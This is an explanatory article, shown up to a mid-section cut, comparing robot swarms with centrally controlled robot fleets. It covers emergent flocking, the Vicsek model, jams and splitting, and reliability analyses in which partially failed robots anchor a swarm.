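# Robot swarms and centrally controlled robot fleets: how distributing control affects safety

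## What separates a robot swarm from a fleet run by one controller?

Engineers coordinate multi-robot systems, which are groups of robots that share a task, in two main ways. In a centrally controlled fleet, one controller gathers information from all the robots and decides what each of them does. In a robot swarm, each robot decides for itself using local sensing and messages from nearby robots, with no permanent controller. In large warehouses, a central planner routes hundreds of mobile robots around the building. The best-known swarm comes from a Harvard laboratory, where about a thousand simple robots arranged themselves into shapes in 2014. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) describes two research traditions that have developed largely separately over two decades.

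Each robot in a swarm follows a local rule, a program that turns what the robot senses and hears nearby into its next action. A rule might be, for example, "Head for unexplored space, but keep two metres from any other robot." When many robots follow local rules at once, the group can show emergent behaviour, a pattern that no single robot's program contains. The idea comes from social insects. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory pointed out in The Engineer's *Hive hopes* that no "brain-ant" directs the colony.

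In everyday use, the word "swarm" is much looser. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, found no agreed definition. Some experts accept two robots as a swarm, and others require at least forty. The study's working definition, robots that coordinate their actions towards a common goal, also covers groups with a central controller. A news story about a "drone swarm" may therefore describe either design, and watching the robots won't always show which, because the difference is in the software.

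### Four ways to search one building

Suppose twenty robots have to search a damaged building for trapped people. The same machines could work under any of four designs.

| Design | Where the information is | Who decides | What the robots must communicate | What a broken link does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrally controlled fleet | One shared map at the controller | The controller, throughout | Observations in, individual orders out | A cut-off robot gets no new orders; losing the controller stops the coordinated search |
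| Scripted fleet | A floor plan beforehand, then one stored route per robot | A planner, before the start | Routes in advance, little afterwards | The robot follows its route, right or wrong |
| Temporary hierarchy | Spread across the robots and passed up to a leader | The leader for the group, each robot for nearby obstacles | Sensor data up and instructions down, between neighbours | The separated robots form a group with its own leader |
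| Flat swarm | In pieces, on every robot | Each robot, throughout | Short messages to neighbours, or none | The robot goes on with what it last heard and may search a room twice |

*PA-SaR* (2026) describes a centrally controlled search-and-rescue system. Its supervisor keeps a record of each robot and victim, and a shared map with layers for fire, victims, robots and explored space. When a robot detects a person, the supervisor creates a rescue task at that spot and keeps it in a backlog until it can assign a robot. Rescue tasks carry a larger reward than exploration tasks, so they take priority. Before it confirms an assignment, the supervisor searches its map for the shortest path from the robot's last reported position to the target. That path can be wrong if the robot has moved since then without getting a message through, for example by climbing the stairs to another floor.

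The controller is also a single point of failure, so losing it stops the whole system. According to *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025), central control requires a decision maker that keeps working, that every robot can reach, and that has enough computing power to plan for all of them. Contact is hard to maintain indoors, and Zhou and Hunt treat losing it inside a building as an expected part of the mission rather than a malfunction. Engineers can reduce the risk of relying on one controller by deciding in advance which robot will replace it. In one scheme that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, the robot with the lowest tail number takes over when the controller fails, provided it has the equipment to lead. This protects against the destruction of a controller but helps less when robots are in a basement that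 no controller can reach.

In a scripted fleet, a central planner works out every robot's path in advance, and each robot then follows its own path separately. Drone light shows are the familiar example, and they have had accidents too. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that such shows count as "true" swarming if the drones follow pre-programmed paths, unaware of one another. Their example is Intel's display for the 2018 Winter Olympics, which used 1,218 drones with no decision-making autonomy. Losing a radio link does not interrupt a script, but the robots cannot replan when their surroundings change. A script therefore suits an empty sky better than a damaged building, where a fallen ceiling can make the floor plan wrong.

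*Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that form a temporary hierarchy by choosing their own leaders, called "brains". Every robot starts as the brain of a group of one. When two robots meet, they compare a quality score, and the robot from the lower-scoring group becomes the other's follower and brings its own followers along. A robot that loses its leader becomes a brain again and keeps whatever followers it had. Twenty robots could split at a stairwell, search two floors under two leaders, and merge again on the way out. In a similar test with eight real robots, the lead robot detected that a member was missing and sent out a party, which found the lost robot and rejoined the group. All five trials succeeded.

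In a *flat swarm*, no robot leads, even briefly. McGuire, de Wagter and colleagues developed this approach for exploring unknown indoor spaces (*Minimal navigation solution for a swarm of tiny flying robots*, 2019). According to TU Delft's *Swarm of tiny drones explores unknown environments*, the drones make no map and deal with each obstacle as they meet it. This avoids computation too demanding for a tiny robot, but makes their paths less efficient. *DM$^3$-Nav* (2026) shows, in simulation, how robots without a leader can avoid crowding into the same rooms. Each robot chooses which edge of the explored area to visit next, using the last positions it received from robots within five metres. The robots don't negotiate, so a robot never waits for a reply. If messages stop, it keeps searching, though its information about the others' positions becomes outdated.

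A flat swarm can still depend on one shared part. The Delft drones relied on a single beacon at their base station, which de Croon, in *a swarm of autonomous tiny flying robots*, did not consider much of a limitation. That may well be right for navigation, but anyone assessing the system's safety would still want to know what all the drones do when the beacon stops transmitting.

Real systems can also fall between these designs or switch from one to another. Zhou and Hunt propose controlling a fleet centrally while its links hold and letting any subgroup that drops out of radio range coordinate locally until it returns. The returning robots then have to reconcile their maps and task lists with the controller's. During a switch, some robots may have changed mode while others have not, and the fleet then has neither the guarantees of central control nor the coherence of a swarm. Zhou and Hunt's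 simulations cover only a planner that runs short of computing time, so the version for a team cut off inside a building remains a proposal.

### Where the computer sits and who decides

Whether control is central or distributed doesn't depend on how many computers run it or where they are. In *MR-STORM*, Evron, Goldsztejn and colleagues (2026) ran both arms of a humanoid robot from one PC, but gave each arm its own controller, which planned for that arm and received the other arm's intended movements. Control was therefore distributed, but if the PC fails, both arms lose their controllers.

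In the centrally controlled groups that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, the controller is one of the robots and travels with the rest. It receives the human's command and assigns the tasks, so one robot makes the decisions even though the whole group shares the work.

The same distinction applies to robots that run on an AI model. If one model steers twenty robots, they are a centrally controlled fleet, however far apart they are. If each robot carries its own copy of the model and acts on its own sensor readings, they are a swarm. The copies still share the model's errors. If the model mistakes a glass wall for an open doorway, every robot is equally prone to that mistake. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many robots fail together from a shared cause. This can happen without AI models too, since every robot in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues ran a local copy of one algorithm.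 Distributing the decisions removes the robots' dependence on a single controller, but can leave them dependent on the same software.

### Reliability and safety

When people call swarms "robust", they often confuse reliability, which means that the group gets its task done, with safety, which means that nobody gets harmed. The robot-arm experiments by Evron and colleagues show how much the two can differ.

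The researchers simulated four arms at the corners of a square of one square metre, reaching for targets near the centre among fixed and moving obstacles. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the researchers counted the targets reached and the steps in which any arm touched an obstacle or another arm. They compared several ways of controlling the same arms:

| Control of the four arms | Targets reached (average) | Steps with contact, out of 500 |
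|---|---|---|
| Independent arms, no shared plans | about 14 | 272.5 |
| Separate controllers, shared plans and a priority rule | about 8 | 13 |
| Separate controllers, shared plans, no priority rule | about 2 | 33 |
| One controller using the same planning method | about 7 | 87.5 |

The independent arms were the most productive and by far the most dangerous. Each arm detected the others' positions but not their planned movements, so it reacted too late. Sharing plans cut contact to about a twentieth. Without the priority rule, two arms that needed the same space would repeatedly withdraw and advance at the same time, a cycle known as livelock. Contact stayed fairly low, but little work got done.

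Central control had mixed results. With the same total computing budget as the four independent arms, the single controller in the last row reached half as many targets, with about a third of the contact. A different central planner, which moved the arms only once it had found a complete joint solution, did badly. In a bin-loading task it often found no solution, and the arms froze. They delivered about half an object per run, against 6.5 for the plan-sharing arms, and mostly avoided contact because they were not moving. Failing to complete a task does not make a system safe, at least when other things are moving around it. In the reaching task, the same planner reached no targets, yet the arms still spent about 63 steps in contact.

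These results come from simulations of four fixed arms, run by the developers of the winning method, and cannot provide collision rates for robots in a corridor. They do show that having one controller or many does not by itself determine reliability or safety, and that the information the separate controllers exchanged mattered more.

In the building, a swarm might visit every room very quickly but knock down a survivor on the stairs. A centrally controlled fleet might halt every robot when the radio fails, injuring nobody but leaving a casualty unfound. The second failure can also lead to a death, but the two need different remedies, because improving coverage does not make the robots less likely to injure people and lowering their speed limit does not help them find anyone sooner.

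### What each side claims

Advocates of swarms usually argue first that they scale. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the standard argument that decentralisation keeps the computation manageable however many robots join, and makes the group more robust by eliminating single points of failure. Military writers add resistance to attack. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, argues that a swarm has no central controller through which an enemy could cripple or hijack all of it, although parts of it remain exposed. Robots that coordinate by watching one another, as flocking birds do, also send no messages that an enemy could jam.

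In his lecture *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, Winfield (2015) lists scalability and robustness among the characteristics of swarm robotics. He also asks how an engineer can find the right local rules in a principled way, and how anyone can validate the behaviour that emerges from them.

Zhu and colleagues, who study swarms themselves, write that behaviours are much easier to design and combine in a centralised system. In a flat swarm, even experienced researchers often need long trial and error to get one slightly new behaviour. Zhou and Hunt write that central planning coordinates robots efficiently and in a way that engineers can verify, as industrial certification requires. Central control also lets an operator monitor and command the whole fleet from one place.

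Supporters of swarms and supporters of central control both claim their approach is faster, but they mean different kinds of speed. A swarm robot that meets a fire can turn round without waiting for permission. But a swarm that has to agree on which half of the building to search first may need many exchanges to decide, and Scharre notes that a controller with good links to every robot could reach an adequate plan sooner.

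Ekelhof and Persi Paoli see a trade-off between predictability and resilience. A central controller passes specific human commands to the group in one step, which makes the group's behaviour easier to predict, but the group's resilience is limited by how many robots can take over the controller's role. A swarm that works out its own way of meeting a general goal can reassign tasks as robots drop out, but its operator is less able to predict what it will do. They rank the architectures on both qualities, but the ranking is relative and based on interviews and expert discussion. They had no operational data because military swarms had not got beyond tests and demonstrations when they wrote.

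## How do simple rules produce group behaviour that nobody programmed?

Flocking is the standard example of emergent behaviour, and three local rules can produce it. A robot moves away from a neighbour that is too close, moves towards its neighbours when they are too far away, and turns to match their direction. Craig Reynolds, a computer-graphics researcher, used rules like these in the 1980s to animate flocks of birds. The robots have no rule for forming a flock, and each can follow these three without information about how many others there are.

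Suppose ten drones take off from a field, scattered and pointing in all directions. Drones that are nearly touching move apart, and stragglers close in. Each drone also turns towards the average heading of the drones around it. If two neighbours happen to point roughly north, a third turns north too, and the three then have more influence on a fourth. Before long the whole group is flying the same way, although no person or robot chose that direction.

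Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2013), in *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots*, turned such rules into a formula for real quadcopters. Each quadcopter repeatedly calculates the velocity it should have, as a sum:

$$\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{desired}} = \mathbf{v}_i^{\text{cruise}} + \mathbf{v}_i^{\text{wall}} + \sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{v}_{ij}^{\text{repel}} + \mathbf{v}_{ij}^{\text{align}}\right)$$

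The cruise term keeps quadcopter $i$ moving at a preferred speed. The wall term turns it back at the edge of a virtual arena, which keeps the group together because the robots don't attract each other. The sum adds the repulsion and alignment effects of every neighbour $j$ within radio range. Repulsion starts when two robots are closer than a set distance and grows as they get closer. Alignment reduces the difference between their velocities and weakens with the square of the distance between them. Nine quadcopters flew under this rule for 20 minutes over a field near Budapest. They crossed the arena together, fell out of line at a virtual wall, and lined up again on a new course.

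### The Vicsek model

Physicists wanted to know how little a group needs in order to move together. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, dropped repulsion and attraction and kept only alignment. Every particle in their model moves at the same constant speed. At each time step it takes the average direction of all particles within a radius $r$, itself included, and adds a random error:

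$$\theta_i(t+1) = \langle \theta(t) \rangle_r + \Delta\theta_i$$

The particle then moves one step in the new direction. The error $\Delta\theta_i$ is a random angle between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$, so $\eta$ sets the amount of noise. At $\eta = 0$ each particle takes exactly the average direction of its neighbours, and at $\eta = 2\pi$ it moves in a completely random direction.

To measure order, Vicsek and colleagues added up all $N$ velocities and divided the length of the result by $N$ times the common speed $v$:

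$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_i\right|$$

If all the particles move the same way, $v_a$ is 1. If their directions cancel out, it is close to 0. The behaviour of 300 particles depended on both noise and crowding:

| Particles per unit area | Noise $\eta$ | What the particles did |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | 0.1 | Formed separate groups, each with its own direction |
| About 6 | 2.0 | Moved randomly, with some correlation |
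| 12 | 0.1 | All moved in one direction |

At a given density, common motion appears only when noise is below a critical level, and at a given noise level it appears only above a critical density. Vicsek and colleagues put the critical noise at about 2.9 for a density of 0.4 particles per unit area, which allows errors of up to 83 degrees to either side. A flock can therefore hold a common course even though each member steers badly, because averaging over neighbours cancels much of the error.

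The density result matters for robots because a swarm's density can change without anyone changing its software. A swarm that keeps together in a corridor may lose its common direction when it spreads out in a hall.

### Feedback, delay and thresholds

Alignment is a positive feedback because the more robots share a direction, the more strongly they turn the rest towards it. Random errors disrupt this alignment. When the two effects roughly balance, a small change in a setting can determine whether the whole group moves in a common direction.

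*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) reports such a threshold in ten real drones flown outdoors. Each drone responded to only two neighbours, and two settings controlled how strongly it was attracted to them and how strongly it aligned with them. The researchers held the attraction setting fixed and varied the alignment setting from 0.025 to 0.4. Between about 0.1 and 0.2, the group changed from a loose cloud with mixed headings to a school flying one way. In simulation, a group of twenty needed about twice the alignment setting of a group of ten to form a school. An engineer who tunes ten drones to fly as a school and then adds ten more with identical software could therefore end up with a loose cloud.

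Verdoucq and colleagues see an advantage in flying near the threshold, because the group reacts most strongly to a disturbance there and can quickly turn away from an intruder. The same sensitivity could presumably magnify a disturbance the drones should ignore, such as a gust.

In *Purely vision-based collective movement of robots* (2024), robots lined up best when they turned moderately in response to what they saw. Those that turned too weakly did not line up, and those that turned too strongly over-reacted and lined up less well.

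Delay adds another difficulty, because a robot then reacts to where its neighbours used to be. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2014), in *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots*, flew ten quadcopters whose position messages took about 0.4 seconds to arrive, and each drone then needed about 1.5 seconds to reach a new velocity. A drone that backs away from another therefore keeps going after the danger has passed, comes too close to a third, and sets that one moving as well. The researchers compare the resulting oscillations to the "ghost" traffic jams that slow-reacting drivers cause on motorways. They had tuned each drone to respond slowly so that it would not overshoot its target speed, but this made the flock less steady.

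Their remedy was the alignment term, which acts like friction between neighbours. In the earlier simulations by Virágh and colleagues, ten drones with a one-second message delay oscillated without the term and flew much more steadily with it. Setting the term too high made the group sluggish, and at extreme values drones that started from rest hardly moved. Delay is not always harmful. Horton and Holubec (2025), in *Order-Disorder Transition and Phase Separation in Delay Vicsek Model*, found that short delays made the ordered state more resistant to noise, while long delays made it less resistant.

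### Splitting, circling, jams and bad decisions

Robot groups can split apart, an unwanted pattern that researchers have produced with real robots. *Biomimetic Algorithms for Coordinated Motion* (2015) describes a trial in which eight robots drifted into three clusters from starting positions chosen to encourage splitting. In another trial, six robots each coordinated with three neighbours until a remote-controlled "predator" robot approached. Each robot then coordinated with only one neighbour, so the whole group was no longer linked together, and it broke in two.

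A flock can also split because it is too wide. When robots on one side turn away from a threat, the turn has to spread from neighbour to neighbour before the far side reacts. *Threat Evasion and Information Propagation in Cognitive Flocks* (2026) gives the greatest width that the signal can cross in time:

$$L^* = \frac{L_1 c_s}{v_0}$$

$L_1$ is the distance the flock covers while turning, $c_s$ is the speed at which the turn spreads through it, and $v_0$ is its flying speed. A flock that flies at 5 metres per second, needs 20 metres to turn, and spreads the turn at 10 metres per second has a width limit of 40 metres. At constant spacing, width grows with the square root of the number of robots, so a flock with four times as many robots is twice as wide. The formula comes from simulated flocks, but it explains how a manoeuvre that works with 50 robots might break up a group of 200.

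A few unusual members can break up a group. In the simulations of *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics* (2026), some agents had a preferred direction and the rest followed their neighbours. The flock fragmented more when more agents had a preference, because some of them left and took followers with them. A strong preference for a slight turn broke up the group as much as a weak preference for a sharp one. A robot with a faulty compass could pull its neighbours away in a similar way. The robots in each fragment would still be following every flocking rule, so a robot that senses only its neighbours would have no sign that anything had gone wrong.

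Endless circling is equally hard to detect from inside, since every robot in a rotating ring is aligned with the robots beside it. There is less evidence that it happens by accident. *Emergent Rotational Order and Re-entrant Global Order of Vicsek Agents* (2025) simulated 300 agents in a noise-free disc surrounded by a noisy region. When the flock met the boundary, it tilted along the edge, turned inwards and began to circle. The simulation shows that a difference in noise between two places can start the circling, but not how often this would happen with real robots.

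Congestion causes the clearest practical harm. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, simulated a planned warehouse system in which thousands of robots hang from rails and carry goods in bags. A path-finding program gives each robot its route, and robots that need the same piece of rail go in order of priority. Deliveries rose steadily with the number of robots entering the system, up to about 10,000 robots per hour. Around that rate, a few of the 96 runs collapsed into a complete jam, and more did at higher rates until all of them jammed. Between the rate where jams began and the rate where every run jammed, runs with the same settings ended either near the maximum number of deliveries or near zero, so their average would show a moderate decline that almost no run had.

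Kuckling and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why such a jam is hard to undo. Robots in the model work alone, share space, or block one another. With some settings, adding one robot to a group at its limit jams the whole group. Removing that robot does not clear the jam, because blocked robots keep blocking others. The operator has to withdraw robots until the group is well below the size at which it failed. A group close to its limit can also perform well for a long time before it collapses, so a short test could end before the problem appears.

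The warehouse system is not a pure swarm, because its design allows for central coordination as well as local agreements at the crossings. Its routes were fixed, but it still jammed in simulation because robots got in one another's way. A centrally controlled fleet in a real building also has to deal with surroundings that its planner does not control. If one robot stops for a fallen box, those behind it stop too, forming a queue that nobody planned and putting the rest of the plan out of date. Once the queue has formed, the central controller has an advantage because it can see the whole floor and send other robots round, whereas a swarm robot may see only the one in front.

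A swarm can also agree on the wrong answer. *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) examines robots that sample two sites and try to agree on the better one. The robots obstruct each other's movements and exchange conflicting information, some of it out of date. Positive feedback can then amplify an early error. If the first few robots overrate the worse site and their neighbours adopt that choice, later robots receive mostly messages favouring it and repeat them. How often this happens depends on the voting rule and the quality of the samples.

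### Working back from the group to the robot

Engineers can try to predict how a group will behave by running a rule on many simulated robots. Usually, though, they need to find a rule that produces a group behaviour they want, and they have no general method for that. The same rule can make ten drones form a school and twenty form a loose cloud, and very different rules can produce the same pattern. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) describes robots with a sensor that detects only whether another robot is ahead. Each robot turns sharply one way if it detects another and sharply the other way if it doesn't. Under the right conditions, the group settles into a rotating circle. An engineer who wanted a circle would be unlikely to find this rule by working backward from the pattern.

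Vega and Nowzari contrast two approaches to group behaviour. Modellers try out rules in simulation to see what the group does, but their findings are very hard to transfer to physical robots. Engineers choose a behaviour first and then write rules to produce it, an approach that generally works only in controlled settings.

In automatic design, a computer searches for the robots' rules. Coppola (2021), in *Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms*, breaks a group goal into local situations that a single robot can recognise, such as having neighbours in certain positions. The group has reached its goal when every robot is in one of its desired situations. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies candidate rules and keeps the best, searching for the rule most likely to bring a robot into those situations. The algorithm considers only one robot's possible surroundings, so it needs far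 less computation than simulating the whole swarm. The designer can use the same description of local situations to look for anything that would prevent the group from ever reaching its goal. Coppola applied the approach to forming patterns, gathering, reaching agreement and foraging.

A good rule can still fail because of the robots' hardware. Coppola also worked on a radio method that tiny drones use to locate one another. It fails when two drones fly parallel, which is how a flocking rule would make them fly.

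Robots in a swarm are never quite identical, because batteries run down, motors wear and sensors drift, but the methods so far mostly treat them as if they were. *Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) proposes designing differences between robots, using five traits from research on animals: boldness, exploration, activity, aggressiveness and sociability. Each robot gets a value between 0 and 1 for each trait that matters to the mission, and the engineer chooses how the values are spread across the swarm. In a nuclear plant, for example, cautious robots would have a hard limit on the radiation level they may enter, while a few bold scouts would have a looser one.

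The benefit is plausible, but the evidence is scattered. Hunt cites simulated patrols in which a group of mostly attentive robots with one exploratory robot did better than a uniform group, but he acknowledges that most existing results concern one trait at a time. He also expects the robots' movements to be hard to predict accurately, so engineers would have to simulate each mix before using it. The fragmenting flocks are a reason to take that step seriously, since a minority with its own preferences split them.

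### What counts as emergent, and can anyone predict it?

Researchers disagree about which group patterns count as emergent. Many require that the pattern arise from interactions between the parts. Others tie emergence to surprise, which is an awkward test because surprise wears off, so a jam of warehouse robots would count as emergent on the first day but not by the end of the week.

Vega and Nowzari distinguish three types of emergence. In *nominal* emergence, the parts don't react to one another, as in a scripted fleet. In *weak* emergence, the parts react to one another, as starlings do in a flock. In *strong* emergence, nobody could reduce the whole to its parts even in principle. Consciousness is the usual proposed example.

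Some researchers argue that the type of emergence depends on the observer. Their example is six dots moving in a circle. The dots could be fixed to one rotating object, like seats on a merry-go-round, or they could be separate objects carried round by the same current, robots following the one-sensor rule, or robots programmed to circle a target. The dots trace the same paths in all four cases, so two observers who know different things about them will classify them differently. Other researchers hold that whether a pattern is emergent doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it. Still others hold that the answer becomes objective once observers agree on what to look at and in how much detail.

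The example may support a narrower conclusion than the one Vega and Nowzari draw. Each of the four groups has one actual mechanism, whether or not an observer knows what it is. Safety depends on that mechanism, which determines what happens when something goes wrong. If someone holds one of the dots still, the merry-go-round stops, the scripted robots carry on, and the reacting robots rearrange themselves. Anyone assessing such a group therefore needs to read its software or disturb it, because a video of normal operation cannot show which mechanism it uses.

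Only strong emergence would be unpredictable in principle, and none of the robot behaviour described here requires it. Engineers have the robots' programs and can simulate them. "Unpredictable" usually means that there is no known way to find out what the robots will do without running the simulation.

Simulation may not be enough to predict what a group will do, however. In the simulator that Verdoucq and colleagues used, the drones changed from a cloud to a school at an alignment setting of 0.05 to 0.075, roughly half the value found outdoors. They attribute the difference mainly to the simulator's simplified model of the drone. In the warehouse, even a perfect simulator could have given only the probability of a jam, because the same settings sometimes led to a jam and sometimes did not.

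Even though the Vicsek model has a single rule, which the researchers knew exactly, simulating too few particles led them to the wrong conclusion about group behaviour. Vicsek and colleagues simulated up to 10,000 particles and concluded that order grows gradually from zero as noise falls. In 2004 Grégoire and Chaté, in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, showed that order sets in abruptly, and that it had looked gradual only because the simulated groups were too small. Horton and Holubec found the same jump with 65,536 and 131,072 agents, and near it their flocks switched back and forth between a more and a less ordered state. A team that tests twenty robots and then deploys two hundred is making the same kind of extrapolation, with a more complicated rule.

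## Does adding robots make the group more reliable?

The argument for redundancy starts from a job that one robot could do alone. If an operator sends ten, the job fails only when all ten fail. Let $p$ be the probability that a robot fails during the mission. If the robots fail independently, the probability that all $N$ of them fail is $p^N$, and the group's reliability, the probability that it completes the job, is

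$$R = 1 - p^N$$

If a robot fails once in ten missions, its reliability is 0.9. The reliability of a pair of these robots is 0.99, and that of a group of three is 0.999. By this calculation, a large group of unreliable robots looks almost certain to succeed. Bjerknes and Winfield write in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* that papers on swarm robotics often take this robustness for granted.

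The formula holds only if one surviving robot can finish the job, failed robots do not hinder the rest, and no common-mode failure disables many robots at once. But many swarm tasks need several working robots at the same time, and some failed robots hinder the others.

### Tasks that need several robots

Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish parallel work from team work. In parallel work, such as patrolling, any one robot could complete the task, and extra robots make it quicker. *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) describes patrols in which a fifth of the robots failed at the same moment and came back later. While they were out, the group's performance fell roughly in proportion to the number of robots lost.

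In team work the result comes from robots interacting, and below some minimum number it does not appear at all. Engineers call this a *k-out-of-N* system: at least $k$ of the $N$ robots must be working. If robots fail at random with a mean time between failures of $M$, one robot is still working at time $t$ with probability $e^{-t/M}$, and the group's reliability is

$$R(t) = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} \left(e^{-t/M}\right)^{i} \left(1 - e^{-t/M}\right)^{N-i}$$

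Each term is the probability that exactly $i$ robots are working, and the sum covers every acceptable number from $k$ to $N$. Setting $k = 1$ gives the redundancy formula.

Bjerknes and Winfield take $M$ to be eight hours, a figure from Carlson and Murphy, who tracked 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years. For a group of ten robots that needs five working, reliability is above 0.99 after 100 minutes but drops to about 0.92 after 200 minutes and 0.71 after 300. The redundancy formula would still give more than 0.999 at 300 minutes.

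Spare robots help in this model. With twenty robots and only five needed, reliability after 300 minutes rises from 0.71 to about 0.998. The benefit depends on the number needed staying at five as the group grows, and on failed robots doing nothing worse than dropping out.

### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield tested both conditions on ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, that had to travel together to an infrared beacon. Each robot steered away from neighbours that were too close. After 2.5 seconds without doing so, it estimated the centre of the robots around it from their flashing infrared lights and turned towards that point.

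Each robot's beacon sensor detects only whether the light reaches it, so no robot can tell where the beacon is. Robots at the front shade those behind. The lit robots keep a slightly larger distance from their neighbours than the shaded ones do, and this difference makes the whole group drift towards the light at about 12 centimetres a minute. In the trials, the effect needed at least five robots.

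*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005), an earlier analysis of a swarm of this type, examined how six possible faults in a robot would affect five group behaviours. The swarm keeps together by radio and surrounds a beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six were serious. All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer travel but still communicated, so the others tried to stay with it. A robot that lost all power did the least harm, because the others steered around it.

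They ranked the faults by their effect on the swarm's task, and a ranking by danger to people could be quite different. A robot with a broken radio wanders off on its own, which they counted as minor for the swarm. They also counted broken avoidance sensors as minor, although a robot with that fault may run into things.

In the e-puck trials, Bjerknes and Winfield compared a dead robot with a partial failure, a fault that leaves a robot unable to do its job but still able to influence others. They ran each case ten times and measured the time from the fault until the last robot to get away had left the failed one behind.

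| Fault in a swarm of ten | Mean escape time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to leave a spot behind at normal speed) | 328 s | 174 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with failed motors and live signals | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with failed motors and live signals | 1,279 s, with the beacon reached in 6 of 10 runs | Not given |

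A robot that failed completely delayed the swarm by about a minute. A robot that could no longer move but still signalled delayed it by more than nine minutes, because the healthy robots kept turning towards it. Their local rule counts every flashing neighbour, whether or not it is moving.

With one anchor, the swarm always got away, though a healthy robot occasionally stayed behind, circling the anchor. With two, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind in the other six. In the four failed runs, eight robots still worked fully, three more than the minimum, so anyone counting working robots would have predicted success.

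Bjerknes and Winfield also considered a robot whose infrared sensors fail. Such a robot could leave the swarm and become a moving obstacle. In the trials, sensor faults slowed the group, but every robot reached the beacon.

*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) proposes a way to distinguish the effect of losing a robot's work from the harm a faulty robot does by staying in the group. Engineers run the swarm with one faulty robot, then again without it. If the group does better without the robot, its presence is making the group perform worse. In the paper's example, 25 robots collect and deliver items. The group tolerated up to three robots that could not communicate, but not even one that could not deliver, presumably because such a robot still picked items up.

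Many tests of "fault tolerance" cover only robots that stop contributing entirely. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), simulated swarms kept foraging, passing through a corridor and searching after some robots failed, but the failed robots contributed nothing further to the group's movement or task. "Partial robot failures" there means that part of the swarm failed, not that a robot half-worked. A reader could easily mistake the result for evidence about anchors, which are half-working robots that still affect the group's movement.

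### Why a larger swarm can do worse

Bjerknes and Winfield then asked what would happen with more than ten robots. In a larger swarm of this kind more robots can fail, and the group takes longer to free itself from each failure. Its speed falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, according to Bjerknes's earlier analysis, while its diameter $d$ grows as $\sqrt{N}$. On average the swarm has to move half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind, so the escape time is

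$$t_s = \frac{d}{2v} = S N$$

where $v$ is the swarm's speed and $S$ is a constant. The measured 879 seconds for ten robots gives $S = 87.9$ seconds per robot.

Other robots can fail during the escape. One anchor among ten was survivable and two often were not, so Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm copes as long as at least 90% of its robots are working, or $k = 0.9N$. They put this value and the escape time into the k-out-of-N formula, again with eight hours between failures. For ten robots, each has a probability of $e^{-879/28800} \approx 0.970$ of surviving the escape time, and the swarm needs nine or ten survivors:

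$$R = 0.970^{10} + 10 \times 0.030 \times 0.970^{9} \approx 0.97$$

The same calculation for larger swarms gives these results:

| Robots | Escape time | Expected share failing in that time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 3% | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6% | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 11% | 0.51 |

Reliability declines because larger swarms take longer to escape. If the swarm could always free itself in 15 minutes, a larger one would be more reliable, because the share of failures would stay near 3% and vary less from its average. When escape time grows in proportion to the swarm's size, the expected share of failures passes the tolerated 10% at about 35 robots. Beyond that size, robots fail faster than the swarm can leave them behind. Better robots raise this limit. A swarm of 70 robots with 24 hours between failures is about as reliable as a swarm of 20 with eight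 hours between failures.

The reliability in the table is the probability that at most a tenth of the robots fail within one escape time. A mission may last many escape times, so its chance of success could be lower.

The trials with ten robots support only part of this. The claim that escape time increases linearly with swarm size is based on trials at that one size, and their results varied widely. Raising or lowering the 879-second average by one standard error, about 130 seconds, puts the estimated reliability of forty robots between 0.38 and 0.64. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the 90% rule is also a guess for larger swarms, and they assume that the swarm stays circular as it grows. The eight-hour figure came from other machines, and Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that e-pucks fail more often because of their battery connector design.

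The most pessimistic assumption is that every failure produces an anchor. If every failed robot stopped working entirely instead, the escape time for ten robots would be 387 seconds rather than 879. With nothing else changed, the reliability of forty robots would then be about 0.94. A real swarm would have a mixture of faults.

The figure of 0.51 is therefore a weak prediction, but the experiment is a much stronger counterexample, since two partially failed robots out of ten were enough to stop a swarm that nominally needed five. Bjerknes and Winfield don't claim that the exact numbers apply to other swarms, but they expect the same decline in any swarm where robots can fail faster than the swarm recovers.

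Winfield had been more optimistic in the earlier paper with Nembrini, which concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust and that their fault tolerance comes without special effort by the designer. Even so, one of the models there pointed the other way. If $p_1$ is the probability that a robot becomes an anchor and $p_6$ the probability that it dies, the swarm's reliability is

$$R = (1 - p_1)^N - p_6^N$$

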